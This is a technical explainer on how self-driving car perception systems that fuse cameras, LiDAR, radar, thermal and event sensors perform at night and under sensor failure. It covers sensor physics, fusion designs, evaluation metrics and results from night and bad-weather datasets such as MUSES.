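# Testing multi-sensor perception at night and under sensor failure

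## Sensors, fusion and the ways they fail

Self-driving cars and many mobile robots carry several kinds of sensor, usually colour cameras, LiDAR (laser ranging) and radar. Software combines their data into one description of the scene, including where the road runs, where the other vehicles and people are, and how fast they are moving. Engineers call this sensor fusion, and they call each kind of sensor data a modality. Using several sensors is useful partly because they have different weaknesses, so one may keep working where another fails. A model that combines sensors does not automatically keep working when one of them fails, so researchers test models on night recordings and on data in which they have damaged or deleted one sensor's data.

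### A pedestrian beyond the headlights

A car is travelling on an unlit road at night with its low beams on, and a person in dark clothes is crossing 90 metres ahead. According to *Headlights*, Brumbelow's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the low beams of a 2024 Subaru Solterra make something in the left lane visible to the driver from 202 feet (62 metres) away, and its high beams do so from 533 feet (162 metres). The pedestrian is therefore too far away for that car's low beams but within reach of its high beams. The low beams that IIHS has tested reach anywhere from 125 to 460 feet (38 to 140 metres). The scene is not unusual. *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, reports that 7,080 pedestrians were killed in US traffic in 2024, 76% of them in the dark.

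A colour (RGB) camera records how much red, green and blue light falls on each pixel. At night, very little light may reach it from a pedestrian, so the pedestrian's pixels hardly differ from those of the road behind. By day, the same camera provides richer information than any other sensor on the car, including colour, texture and lettering, but it never measures distance directly.

LiDAR provides its own light, sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes to produce a point cloud, a set of positions in 3D (*A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI*, 2025). The number of points that land on the pedestrian depends on the unit. *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024), a driving dataset from Switzerland, used a LiDAR with a range of 200 metres and an average angular resolution of 0.2 degrees. At 90 metres, neighbouring points would be about 30 centimetres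 apart, so a standing adult would return perhaps five to ten of them. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the dataset used in many of the detection tests, lists a LiDAR range of at most 70 metres, so its unit might return no points from an adult at 90 metres.

Radar does the same with radio waves and reaches further, 200 to 300 metres according to Caesar and colleagues. It also uses the Doppler shift of the echo to measure radial velocity, the speed at which something approaches or recedes. Newer "4D" radars measure the height of each return as well as its distance, direction and velocity, and the strength of the echo varies with the target's material, shape and pose, according to *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Radar points are sparser than LiDAR's and do not trace an outline. Software can still tell a walker's torso, arms and legs apart if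 the velocity readings are fine enough, as in a system that *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. But someone crossing at a right angle to the beam has hardly any radial velocity of their own, so the cue is weak in this scene.

A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, so a person on a cool road stands out without headlights. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that thermal images have lower resolution and no colour.

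An event camera records changes in brightness instead of full images. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, only when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a set threshold. The event records the pixel, the time, and whether the brightness rose or fell. *Event-based Vision* (2019) gives the dynamic range of these cameras as 140 decibels, a brightness ratio of ten million to one, compared with 60 decibels, or a thousand to one, for ordinary cameras. But a dark figure moving across a dark background triggers few events, because few pixels change much in brightness. *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026) notes that both thermal and event cameras remain rare in public city-driving data.

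Many studies also list depth as a modality. A depth map is an image in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour, and it can come from a stereo pair, a dedicated depth camera or a simulator. The source matters because a depth camera works well in low light but only at short range, and would probably miss a pedestrian at 90 metres, whereas a simulator can compute depth from the geometry of its virtual world.

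No sensor is best in all conditions. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates the camera "medium" at night and "poor" in fog, LiDAR "high" at night and "poor" in fog, and radar "high" in both.

### Tasks and scores

Three tasks recur in the tests. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel, so two pedestrians who overlap in the image merge into one patch of "person". Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptic Segmentation*, proposed a second task, panoptic segmentation, which keeps them apart. Every pixel gets a class, and pixels of countable things (people, cars) also get a number for the individual object, while amorphous stuff (road, sky) needs none. In 3D object detection, the model outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with a class, a position, a size and a heading.

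Segmentation scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a pedestrian covers 8 pixels and the model labels 6 pixels as "person", 5 of them correctly, the intersection is 5, the union is 8 + 6 − 5 = 9, and the IoU is 5/9, or about 0.56. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the IoU of all classes, so it can hide a failure on one of them. DELIVER, a simulated driving dataset common in sensor-failure tests, has 25 classes, so a model that began missing every pedestrian but segmented the other classes as well as before would lose at most 4 points of mIoU out of 100.

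Panoptic quality (PQ) counts objects as well as pixels. A predicted segment matches a true one only if their IoU exceeds 0.5. For each class,

$$PQ = \frac{\text{sum of IoU over matched segments}}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

where TP is the number of matches, FP the number of predicted segments without a true partner, and FN the number of true segments that the model missed. The pedestrian above just passes as a match. If a second pedestrian in the same image goes unnoticed, PQ for the class is 0.56 / 1.5, about 0.37.

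For boxes, Caesar and colleagues replaced overlap with distance, because a pedestrian has so small a footprint that a slight error of position leaves no overlap at all. A predicted box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground. Average precision then summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of predicted boxes that are real) and recall (the share of real objects found). Its mean over all classes and over four distances, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, is mAP. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes:

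$$NDS = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,mAP + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_i)\big)\Big]$$

The five errors *e* are in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing. They cover only objects that the model found, so NDS can fall less than mAP when losing a sensor makes the model miss objects. Both scores remain standard, and *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) uses them in this form.

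### Where the data meet

Fusion can happen at three points, and the choice affects how far a fault spreads. Early fusion merges raw data, for instance by projecting radar points onto the camera image with a calibration matrix (which relates one sensor's position and angle to another's), and one network processes the result. Middle fusion gives each sensor its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into numerical features, and then merges the features. Wei and colleagues call it the most widely used kind. In late fusion, each sensor's branch makes its own predictions, and the software merges only those. If the camera fails, the system loses that branch's predictions but keeps the other's. However, late fusion can't combine weak signals in the two sensors' data that together might have revealed a pedestrian.

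Middle fusion needs a common space for image features and 3D points. Many driving models use a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid around the vehicle. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) converts LiDAR features to this grid by flattening them along the vertical. Camera features are harder to convert because a pixel has a direction but no distance. The network estimates a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres, places a copy of the pixel's features at each distance, weighted by that probability, and pools the copies that fall into the same grid cell. Six cameras produce about two million of these copies per frame. The model then joins the camera grid to the LiDAR grid, and further layers compensate for small misalignments.

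The weakness of this arrangement is that bad features in the shared grid can suppress good ones from the other sensor, as *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) argues.

Designs also differ in how much they rely on the colour camera. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (Liao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) sorts segmentation models into three groups. RGB-centred models, of which CMNeXt is the usual example, use the camera as the main input and supplement it with selected information from the other sensors. Equal-contribution models merge all modalities equally. Adaptive-selection models use the data to determine which modality should lead. *MAGIC++* (Zheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) does this by averaging the features of all sensors and ranking each sensor by its similarity to the average. This rule is sensible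 and takes little computation, but on a dark, wet night the sensor least similar to the average may be the only one with a usable signal.

These labels describe a model's design, but training can produce a dependence that its designers did not intend. In modality dominance, a trained model relies so heavily on one sensor that it makes little use of the others. The dominant sensor in 3D detection is often LiDAR, which supplies the geometry, so a detector may perform far better without its camera than without its LiDAR.

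### Five kinds of failure

The tests imitate several distinct faults, and success against one is weak evidence about another.

- A missing modality delivers nothing. Testers usually feed the model zeros in place of the image, or an empty point cloud. This resembles a cut cable more than it resembles night, when a camera still sends a picture with street lamps and other cars' lights in it.
- A partly missing modality has gaps. Liao and colleagues set a random share of each sensor's data to zero; for LiDAR, Zhang and colleagues narrow the field of view or remove some of the beams.
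- A corrupted modality arrives in the expected form with degraded content, through noise, blur, weather or dirt. Liao and colleagues use Gaussian noise to stand for electronic noise and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) to stand for dead pixels or dust. The data still look valid to the software, which makes this fault harder to notice than an empty input.
- With a miscalibrated sensor the data are sound, and the software has the wrong figures for where the sensor points. Liu and colleagues compute the grid cell of every camera point in advance, a shortcut that holds only while the camera's lens settings and mounting stay the same. A camera knocked one degree sideways shifts the pedestrian at 90 metres by about 1.6 metres.
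- Delayed data are correct but old. Sensors run at different rates (12 images and 20 LiDAR sweeps a second in nuScenes), and Caesar and colleagues triggered each camera as the laser swept across its view to keep the two aligned. At 50 miles an hour a car covers 2.2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a lag of that length can put a camera's pedestrian and a LiDAR's pedestrian in different places.

### Judging a loss

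A model that loses a sensor will normally score lower, and the obvious baseline for measuring the drop is the same model's score on undamaged data. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports its results this way, with 67.3% of the full-sensor mAP left after a complete LiDAR failure. This percentage measures how much performance is lost, but not whether the fused model still makes good use of the remaining sensors.

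A fused model that has lost a sensor is better compared with a model trained from the start on the surviving sensor alone. For mapping the road layout, Liu and colleagues report 56.6 mIoU with cameras only and 62.7 with cameras and LiDAR. If the fused model lost its LiDAR and scored 58, the loss would be reasonable. If it scored 40, it would be worse than the camera-only model, and the sensible response would be to switch to that model.

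Degradation is therefore graceful if the score falls gradually from the clean score as inputs get worse, and does not fall below what the remaining sensors could achieve alone. Zhang and colleagues call the opposite "cliff-like". The single-sensor baseline also applies to corrupted data, since a noisy camera is doing harm if it makes a fused model score lower than a LiDAR-only one. However, a poorly trained camera-only baseline makes almost any fused model look graceful, so the baseline and the fused model need the same training data and, as far as possible, the same network.

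### The origin of corruption tests

By 2000, speech researchers were testing recognisers on recordings with added noise. For images, the standard method comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 artificial corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. The corruptions fall into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), and each has five severity levels. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of the data, and the benchmark's rules forbid training on them. ImageNet-C measures average performance over common faults, whereas a deliberate attacker looks for the worst case. *SoK* (2026) surveys deliberate attacks on vehicle sensors.

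Hendrycks and Dietterich also separated the total error under corruption from the increase over the clean error. A classifier with a higher clean error than another can make more mistakes under corruption even if its error increases less.

The 15 corruptions do not include night. The closest are changes in brightness and contrast, and the Gaussian noise that can appear in low light. Applying the method to a car with several sensors, rather than to single photographs, also requires deciding which sensors each condition should degrade, and how. In Zhang and colleagues' weather tests, simulated fog degrades the images and thins out the LiDAR points, while simulated night changes only the images.

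## What darkness does to cameras and to other sensors

Changing only the camera images is a reasonable way to simulate a clear night, because LiDAR and radar supply their own illumination and darkness hardly affects them. A colour camera depends on light from street lamps, headlights and the sky, and when there is too little of it, the image loses information that later processing cannot fully restore.

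### Too few photons

During an exposure, the photons that land on a pixel release electrons, and the camera measures how many the pixel has collected. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies even when the scene stays the same. If the average count is *N*, a single measurement typically differs from it by about the square root of *N*, an error called shot noise. Cooling a sensor or improving its circuits reduces other kinds of noise, but shot noise comes from light itself, and *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) treats it as a fundamental limit for ordinary cameras.

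The electronics then add read noise, a random error σ that does not depend on the amount of light. Together the two give the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$SNR = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + \sigma^2}}$$

With a read noise of 3 electrons, a well-lit pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000/√10,009, or about 100. A dim pixel that collects 25 electrons has a ratio of 25/√34, or about 4.

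Better electronics would help the dim pixel only a little. In *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) divide read noise into a part that arises before amplification and a usually much larger part that arises after it. Higher amplification makes the second part negligible. But even with no read noise, 25 electrons would give a signal-to-noise ratio of only 5.

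If a pixel on the road collects 25 electrons at night and a pixel on the dark coat of the pedestrian in the earlier example collects 20, the difference is 5 electrons, and the noise on that difference is about 8. In daylight 400 times as strong, the same two pixels would collect 10,000 and 8,000 electrons, a difference of 2,000 with a noise of about 134. Brightening the night image 400-fold in software multiplies the noise along with the difference.

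Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces random noise but loses detail. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the random noise to a quarter, here 2 electrons, so the 5-electron difference is enough to distinguish the coat from the road. For a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, it also shrinks the image of an adult 90 metres away from about 28 pixels tall and 8 wide to 7 by 2. Yang and colleagues calculate that coarser pixels can still be the better choice in dark areas, because the noise would have hidden the fine detail anyway. Averaging also leaves some noise. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) uses a noise model in which one component shifts every pixel in a row by the same amount, so averaging along the row does not remove it.

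### Longer exposures and motion blur

The obvious way to collect more photons is to keep the shutter open for longer, which works if nothing moves. For an object crossing the view at right angles, *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to

$$\text{blur in pixels} = \frac{\text{speed} \times \text{exposure time} \times \text{focal length in pixels}}{\text{distance}}$$

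A cyclist crossing 20 metres away at 5 metres a second moves 15 centimetres during a 30-millisecond exposure. With the same focal length of 1,500 pixels, the image smears by about 11 pixels, and anything narrower than 15 centimetres, such as a leg or the bicycle's frame, blends into the background. Cutting the exposure to 3 milliseconds reduces the smear to about one pixel, but it also reduces the dim pixel's signal from 25 electrons to 2.5 and its signal-to-noise ratio to less than 1.

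Frame rate also limits exposure time, since a camera that takes 30 images a second cannot expose any of them for more than 33 milliseconds. In *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), a study of cameras that read a driver's heart rate from the face, the camera had to run at 45 frames a second, which capped the exposure at about 22 milliseconds. In near-darkness, no refinement of the exposure control could make up for the missing light. *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded matching day and night images on a closed test field in China. It lowered the camera's frame rate from 10 a second by day to 6 at night to allow longer exposures, and kept the car to roughly 9 mph to prevent blur. Its night images are therefore probably sharper and cleaner than the same camera would produce in ordinary traffic.

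Camera designers can instead trade resolution for light by using larger pixels, which collect more photons, though fewer fit on a sensor of the same size. *JOCA* (2025) optimises a simulated camera's hardware and settings together for object detection, and the optimisation leads to larger pixels when noise and blur are expected.

### Headlights, glare and lost colour

Headlights supply some of the missing light over a limited distance. IIHS defines that distance as how far the beam delivers at least 5 lux near the ground, about five times the light of a full moon on a clear night. The low beams in its tests ranged from 125 to 460 feet, which at 50 mph gives a driver about 2 to 6 seconds to recognise a hazard and respond.

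The Texas road-design rules, TxDOT's *4.11 Sight Distance*, allow 424 feet (129 metres) for stopping from 50 mph on level ground, with 184 feet for the driver to react and 240 feet for braking. These figures are cautious, to cover drivers who are slow to stop. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, estimates that the average driver needs 235 feet (72 metres). That is still more than the average reach of low beams, which IIHS put at just over 200 feet when 29% of headlights earned its "good" rating. The average has probably grown since, because 46% of headlights on 2026 models earn that rating.

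An automated car may stop sooner. If its software reacts in half a second and it brakes twice as hard as the Texas rules assume, it needs about 157 feet (48 metres) to stop from 50 mph and 287 feet (87 metres) from 70 mph. It could stop within a 200-foot beam at 50 mph but not at 70 mph. The 5-lux boundary is a standard for headlights, and a camera may detect a pedestrian some way beyond it or fail well short of it, depending on the camera's lens and exposure and the pedestrian's clothing.

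Other cars' headlights cause a different problem by filling the camera's pixels to capacity. A pixel can hold a limited number of electrons, and the ratio of that capacity to the read noise is the sensor's dynamic range. With a capacity of 10,000 electrons and a read noise of 3, the range is about 3,300 to 1. If the exposure gives the road 25 electrons per pixel, anything more than 400 times as bright as the road fills its pixels completely. An oncoming headlamp is far brighter than that, so the pixels it fills show only that the light exceeded their limit.

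Glare also spreads, because the lens and the windscreen scatter some of the headlamp's light across neighbouring pixels. Suppose it adds 1,000 electrons to each pixel showing the road or the pedestrian's coat. Software can subtract the 1,000 electrons but not the shot noise they add, so the noise on the 5-electron difference rises from about 8 electrons to about 45. Brumbelow reports that glare is a contributing factor in only 1 or 2 of every 1,000 night-time crashes, but that figure describes human drivers and may not apply to cameras.

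Darkness also makes a camera's colours less accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues identify errors in the black level as a main source of false colour. The black level is the small value a pixel gives even in total darkness, and the camera subtracts it from every reading. The correct value shifts with exposure time and sensor temperature, so the one stored with the image can be slightly wrong. The error is too small to matter in daylight, but low-light processing may amplify the readings 100 to 200 times, and the error with them. If the true red, green and blue readings are 4, 5 and 3, and the stored black level is 2 too low, the camera records 6, 7 and 5, which is a greyer colour. In real images, the error often gives dark areas a purplish tint. Traffic lights and brake lights are bright enough to keep their colour unless they saturate their pixels.

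### What the other sensors lose

LiDAR works at least as well at night as by day, because its receiver no longer has to separate the laser's echo from sunlight. Its weakness is anything in the air that scatters light. In fog thick enough to remove 95% of a beam over 100 metres, a pulse that travels to an object 20 metres away and back keeps about 30% of its energy. If the object is 90 metres away, the pulse keeps less than half of one percent, before counting the normal weakening with distance. *DGFusion* (Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes LiDAR as accurate for nearby objects in fog and snowfall but quickly worse with distance. Snowflakes, and the spray behind a lorry on a wet road, also send back echoes, which appear in the point cloud as objects that aren't there. For MUSES, Brödermann and colleagues had annotators label the camera images instead of the point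 clouds, partly because bad weather left too few usable LiDAR points to label distant cars in 3D.

Radar waves are a few millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. But metal and concrete reflect them well, and an echo may reach the receiver by more than one route. Radar calculates distance as half the length of the round trip. If a wave travels 90 metres straight to a pedestrian and returns along a 94-metre path via a guard rail, the radar registers a false second object 92 metres away, in the direction of the rail. Such multipath echoes produce the strong noise that Brödermann and colleagues list as radar's main drawback.

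Radar also measures direction coarsely. The unit used for MUSES measures distance to within about 4 centimetres, but its angular resolution of 0.9 degrees corresponds to 1.4 metres at the pedestrian's distance, so it can't distinguish someone from the parked car they are stepping out from behind. It completes four scans a second, so a car travelling at 50 mph moves 5.6 metres between scans.

A thermal camera needs no light, but it needs a difference in temperature. The total power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the outside of a pedestrian's clothing is at 28°C and the road is at 8°C, the clothing radiates about 32% more than an equal area of road. On a summer night, when the asphalt is still at 26°C, the difference is under 3%. The two surfaces can also reach the same temperature and then swap which is warmer, an effect called thermal crossover.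 Momoh and Ahmed (2026) note in *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* that a lack of surface texture adds to the difficulty. Ordinary windscreen glass blocks this radiation, so a car's thermal camera has to be mounted outside, where the lens gets dirty.

Event cameras have no fixed exposure, so they largely avoid the trade-off between blur and noise. However, they barely register anything that stays still in the image. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which simulated fixed cameras watching a motorway, points out that a stopped vehicle, one of the worst hazards there, produces almost no events. When the camera is on a moving car, the background shifts across the image, but an object straight ahead hardly moves until it is close. At 50 mph, the image of a pedestrian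 90 metres ahead widens by about a fifth of a pixel in a tenth of a second.

Darkness affects event cameras too, because random variation in weak light can trigger false events. Brödermann and colleagues lowered their event camera's sensitivity by hand to limit this noise in low light, but this makes the camera even more likely to miss a dark coat against a dark road.

### What better cameras and software recover

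High-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging usually combines several exposures, short ones for the headlamps and long ones for the shadows. In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) consider repeated captures too slow for a moving car and propose a sensor whose pixels reset to zero when full and keep counting. A pixel with a capacity of 10,000 electrons that receives 23,000 would give a reading of 3,000, and software would have to infer the two resets from the surrounding pixels. Detection on the reconstructed images was about as accurate as on conventional HDR images and much better than on overexposed ones. *High-Speed Full-Color HDR Imaging via Unwrapping Modulo-Encoded Spike Streams* (2026) uses the same principle and shows driving scenes in which its reconstruction reveals pedestrians that a detector misses with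 other methods. However, it simulated the sensor's readings from existing HDR images.

These sensors solve the problem of too much light. For dim scenes, Yang and colleagues suggest amplifying each part of the image by a different amount, so that dark areas get a high gain without the bright ones overflowing. They estimate that this would extend the dynamic range about tenfold, but they have not yet built the pixel-by-pixel version in hardware. The method would suppress read noise but not shot noise. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026), a review, recommends using short, sharp exposures and removing noise from the raw sensor data, but it still describes a trade-off between sharpness, noise, shadow detail and highlights.

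Raw data are the sensor's readings before the camera turns them into a picture for people to view. That conversion smooths away noise and compresses the range of brightness, which can erase faint detail. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) reports that training on raw images improves detection in low light, but also that labelled raw datasets contain thousands of images, compared with a million in ImageNet. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ILLRAW*, replaced a detector's first layer with a small module that estimates how bright each part of the raw image is and combines the colour channels accordingly. They tested it on AODRaw, a collection of 7,785 real raw photographs. Average precision rose from 16.1 with ordinary images to 20.9 in low light, and from 21.0 to 26.7 in normal light. Raw processing therefore improved detection by a similar proportion in both conditions and hardly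 narrowed the gap between them, with the low-light score rising from 77% to 78% of the normal-light score.

Low-light enhancement processes a finished picture to make it look like a daytime one. A network can learn what roads and cars usually look like and fill in the dark areas to match, which is useful when the guess is right. But the guess comes from the training images, and the camera did not receive the light needed to confirm it.

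The DarkDriving images are a good test because each night image has a daytime counterpart taken from within a few centimetres of the same place. Wang and colleagues used a standard detector to look only for cars in the night images and in versions brightened by each of six enhancement methods. Average precision was 0.316 on the unprocessed images. SNR-Aware raised it to 0.363, and the other five methods lowered it. Retinexformer lowered it to 0.173, even though its output was far closer to the daytime photographs than the night images were by a pixel-by-pixel measure (23.7 decibels against 6.6). It may have removed faint edges that the detector was using.

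Wang and colleagues also trained a detector further on daytime images from the test field. Its score at night was only 0.166, and SNR-Aware raised it to 0.550. This gain is probably overstated. The researchers split each drive at random into training and test images, so the enhancer is likely to have learned from daytime photographs of the same stretches of road.

The gains from enhancement were smaller on night images from nuScenes, where no such overlap exists. The best enhancement method raised a camera-only 3D detector's score from 0.134 to 0.176. A detector that combined cameras with radar scored 0.435 on the same scenes without enhancement. The gap between the two detectors without enhancement is about seven times the gain from enhancement, but they differ in more than the radar, so the whole gap can't be credited to it.

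### One sensor or several

On a clear night, the colour camera's images deteriorate badly and an event camera's output becomes noisier, but LiDAR and radar work about as well as they do by day. A test can imitate these conditions fairly well by degrading the images and leaving the other data intact. This method imitates fog and heavy rain poorly, because both weaken the camera and the LiDAR together, and rain also leaves water on their covers. Tests of bad weather therefore have to degrade several sensors in the same scene, by amounts that match the same fog or rain.

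Sensors can also fail together because of how they are mounted on the car. The MUSES recording car had its colour camera and event camera in one waterproof box, behind a single acrylic window that the team coated to repel water and wiped regularly. A smear on that window could spoil both cameras' images, even though the two respond to darkness quite differently.

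## Recorded night and bad-weather datasets

Recordings made in real fog or rain capture how the weather degrades each sensor, so nobody has to estimate the effect. Labelling them is difficult because people have to mark the position of every car and pedestrian, which is hardest in the dark or foggy parts of a scene, where correct labels matter most for testing.

### From single cameras to several sensors

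Early collections of difficult driving scenes used only colour cameras. Dark Zurich (2020) contains night driving, and ACDC (2021) covers fog, rain and snow as well. Both include images of the same places in good conditions.

For MUSES, Brödermann and colleagues trained a camera-only model on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes without night or bad weather, and tested it in conditions missing from its training. It reached 83.7 mIoU on Cityscapes, 65.7 on ACDC and 58.9 on MUSES. The same network scored 77.1 on MUSES after training on MUSES. Part of that gain probably comes from training on Swiss streets, but a model trained only on daytime images is a poor baseline for a night test. The camera-only models in the comparisons below all had night images in their training data.

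Other teams added sensors to their recordings. *DSERT-RoLL*, by Cho, Kang and colleagues, reports that Seeing Through Fog (2020) has 13,500 labelled samples from LiDAR, radar, colour cameras and a thermal camera, and that K-Radar (2022) has 35,000 frames from 4D radar, LiDAR and colour cameras. Both datasets label objects with boxes, so they can test whether a detector finds a car in fog but not whether a model can tell the road from the pavement in the dark.

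### Recording and labelling MUSES

MUSES contains 2,500 images with every part of the scene labelled, recorded on drives between November 2022 and July 2023. Each image has matching data from an event camera, a LiDAR, a radar and a positioning unit. The day images include 500 in clear weather and 1,000 in fog, rain or snow. The 1,000 night images are split equally among clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Bad weather therefore makes up two thirds of the day images and three quarters of the night images, close enough that weather mostly doesn't confound a comparison of day with night.

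The team drove each difficult route again on a clear day. They also took the training and test images from different places, which avoids the overlap that probably inflated some of the DarkDriving results. However, the test set has only 750 images. About 300 of them were taken at night, or roughly 75 for each kind of night weather.

Annotators labelled each image in two stages. In the first, they saw only the colour image and gave each pixel one of 19 classes, or marked it as unknown if they could not tell. They separated individual cars and people where they could. In the second, they revised their labels using brightened versions of the image, the event and LiDAR data, the frames just before and after, and the recording from the clear day. The work took 4.6 hours per image on average. The final labels contain about 1.5 times as many individual objects as the first-stage labels.

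The two stages also produce a difficulty map, which marks a pixel as difficult if its class changed between the stages or was still unknown at the end. At night 44% of pixels are difficult, compared with 10% by day.

Brödermann and colleagues scored one camera-only model against both sets of labels. With the first-stage labels, which were drawn from camera images alone, it reached 58.3 PQ by day and 51.7 at night, a gap of 6.6 points. With the final labels, it reached 49.4 and 39.4, a gap of 10 points. The first-stage labels understated the drop at night by about a third because they left out many objects that the camera had failed to show.

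The second stage reduces this problem but does not remove it. Pixels that stayed unknown are not scored, and a pedestrian who left no trace in any of the recordings is not labelled, so a model is not penalised for missing them. The clear-day drive can show that a dark shape is a wall, but not whether someone was standing in front of it that night.

### Scores that allow for uncertainty

Some parts of a night image contain too little information to label, so it may be better for a model to mark them as uncertain. MUSES rewards this with a variant of panoptic quality (PQ) for which the model also outputs a confidence for each pixel.

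Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, and 40 of them are in shadow so deep that annotators could label them only in the second stage. A model labels 50 of the 60 lit pixels correctly and none of the dark ones. The IoU is 50/100, which does not exceed 0.5, so the pedestrian counts as missed under ordinary PQ. If the model also marks the 40 dark pixels as uncertain, the new score excludes them when matching segments. The IoU becomes 50/60, or 0.83, and the pedestrian counts as found. The score then counts the 40 dark pixels as correct, which gives a final IoU of 0.9. A model can't raise its score by marking every pixel as uncertain, because a pixel marked uncertain counts as an error if it was easy to label.

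A camera-only model scored 46.9, the same as its ordinary PQ, when every pixel was assigned full confidence. When Brödermann and colleagues used confidence values calculated from the model's own outputs, the score fell to 44.3. Perfect knowledge of which pixels were difficult would have raised it to 75.2. The model's confidence was therefore a poor guide to where the image had failed. The score is meant only for camera-only models, since LiDAR data may justify high confidence about a pedestrian whom the camera image doesn't show.

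### Camera-only and multi-sensor results on MUSES

Brödermann and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five sensor combinations to find out what the other sensors add. The fused models convert LiDAR, radar and event data into images that line up with the camera's, and treat the camera as the main input. Every model's sensors all worked during the test, so the scores measure the benefit of extra sensors but not the effect of losing one.

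| Sensors (scores in PQ) | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 39.4 |
| Camera + events | 52.1 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 42.2 |
| Camera + radar | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Camera + LiDAR | 54.2 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| All four | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 49.7 |

The three extra sensors add 4.7 points by day and 10.3 at night. Adding LiDAR alone gives 8.6 points at night. The four-sensor model still does worse at night than by day, but the gap is 4.4 points, compared with 10 without the extra sensors.

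The extra sensors help least in fog, with a gain of 3.8 points. This may be because LiDAR detects less in fog. A scan has a third fewer LiDAR points than in clear weather, and only 3% of them lie beyond 40 metres, compared with 13% in clear weather. In fog, 22% of the labelled objects returned no LiDAR points. Fog should affect radar much less, but radar alone added only 3 points of gain, possibly because its angular resolution is too coarse to help much with drawing outlines.

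The rain and snow scores come from unusually clean equipment, since the team coated and wiped both the LiDAR's cover glass and the cameras' window. Some droplets still blurred the images, but a car in ordinary use would collect more water and dirt, so the camera-only scores in particular are probably too high. The snow scores are also uncertain because *DGFusion*, by Brödermann and colleagues, lists different snow scores for the same models, 45.1 for camera-only and 50.5 for four-sensor, although its figures for the other conditions agree with the earlier ones. The extra sensors add between 5 and 6 points in both sets of snow scores.

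Newer networks score higher with the same sensors. *DGFusion* lists OneFormer, a camera-only network, at 57.6 by day and 47.8 at night, and its own newer four-sensor network at 60.9 and 59.0. OneFormer beats the original four-sensor model by day and nearly matches it at night, so some of the apparent effect of sensors in older comparisons may be due to the network. But OneFormer loses almost 10 points at night, while *DGFusion*'s network loses only about 2.

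### People and riders

The overall scores are averages over 19 classes. Two of these, "person" and "rider" (someone on a bicycle or motorcycle), cover the people a car might hit.

| Sensors (scores in PQ) | Person, day | Person, night | Rider, day | Rider, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 34.8 | 32.6 | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Camera + LiDAR | 41.5 | 43.2 | 26.2 | 33.0 |
| All four | 42.1 | 42.3 | 28.6 | 37.9 |

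The camera-only model does almost as well on people at night as by day, and no worse on riders. Sky, vegetation, trucks and buses account for about three quarters of its 10-point loss. Its score falls from 95.7 to 49.4 for sky and from 84.0 to 43.4 for vegetation, presumably because a black sky and black trees look much the same. Confusing the two is unlikely to cause a crash. The fall for trucks, from 30.0 to zero, would be far more serious, though a score of exactly zero suggests that the night test images contain very few of them.

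The scores for people do not show that the camera sees them equally well in the dark, because the people labelled at night are an easier group than those labelled by day. Labelled people and vehicles are 38 metres away on average at night and 44 metres by day, a difference that Brödermann and colleagues attribute to distant objects being harder to identify and label in the dark. The night labels are therefore likely to leave out a pedestrian 90 metres ahead, beyond the low beams.

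Comparing models on the same night images avoids this problem. With all four sensors, the score for people rises by 9.7 points at night, compared with 7.3 by day. For riders, it rises by 18.5 points at night, about twice the daytime gain, but riders are rare in the dataset, so the size of that gain is uncertain. For people at night, the camera and LiDAR alone score slightly higher than all four sensors together. The best night scores are low, at 43 for people and 38 for riders.

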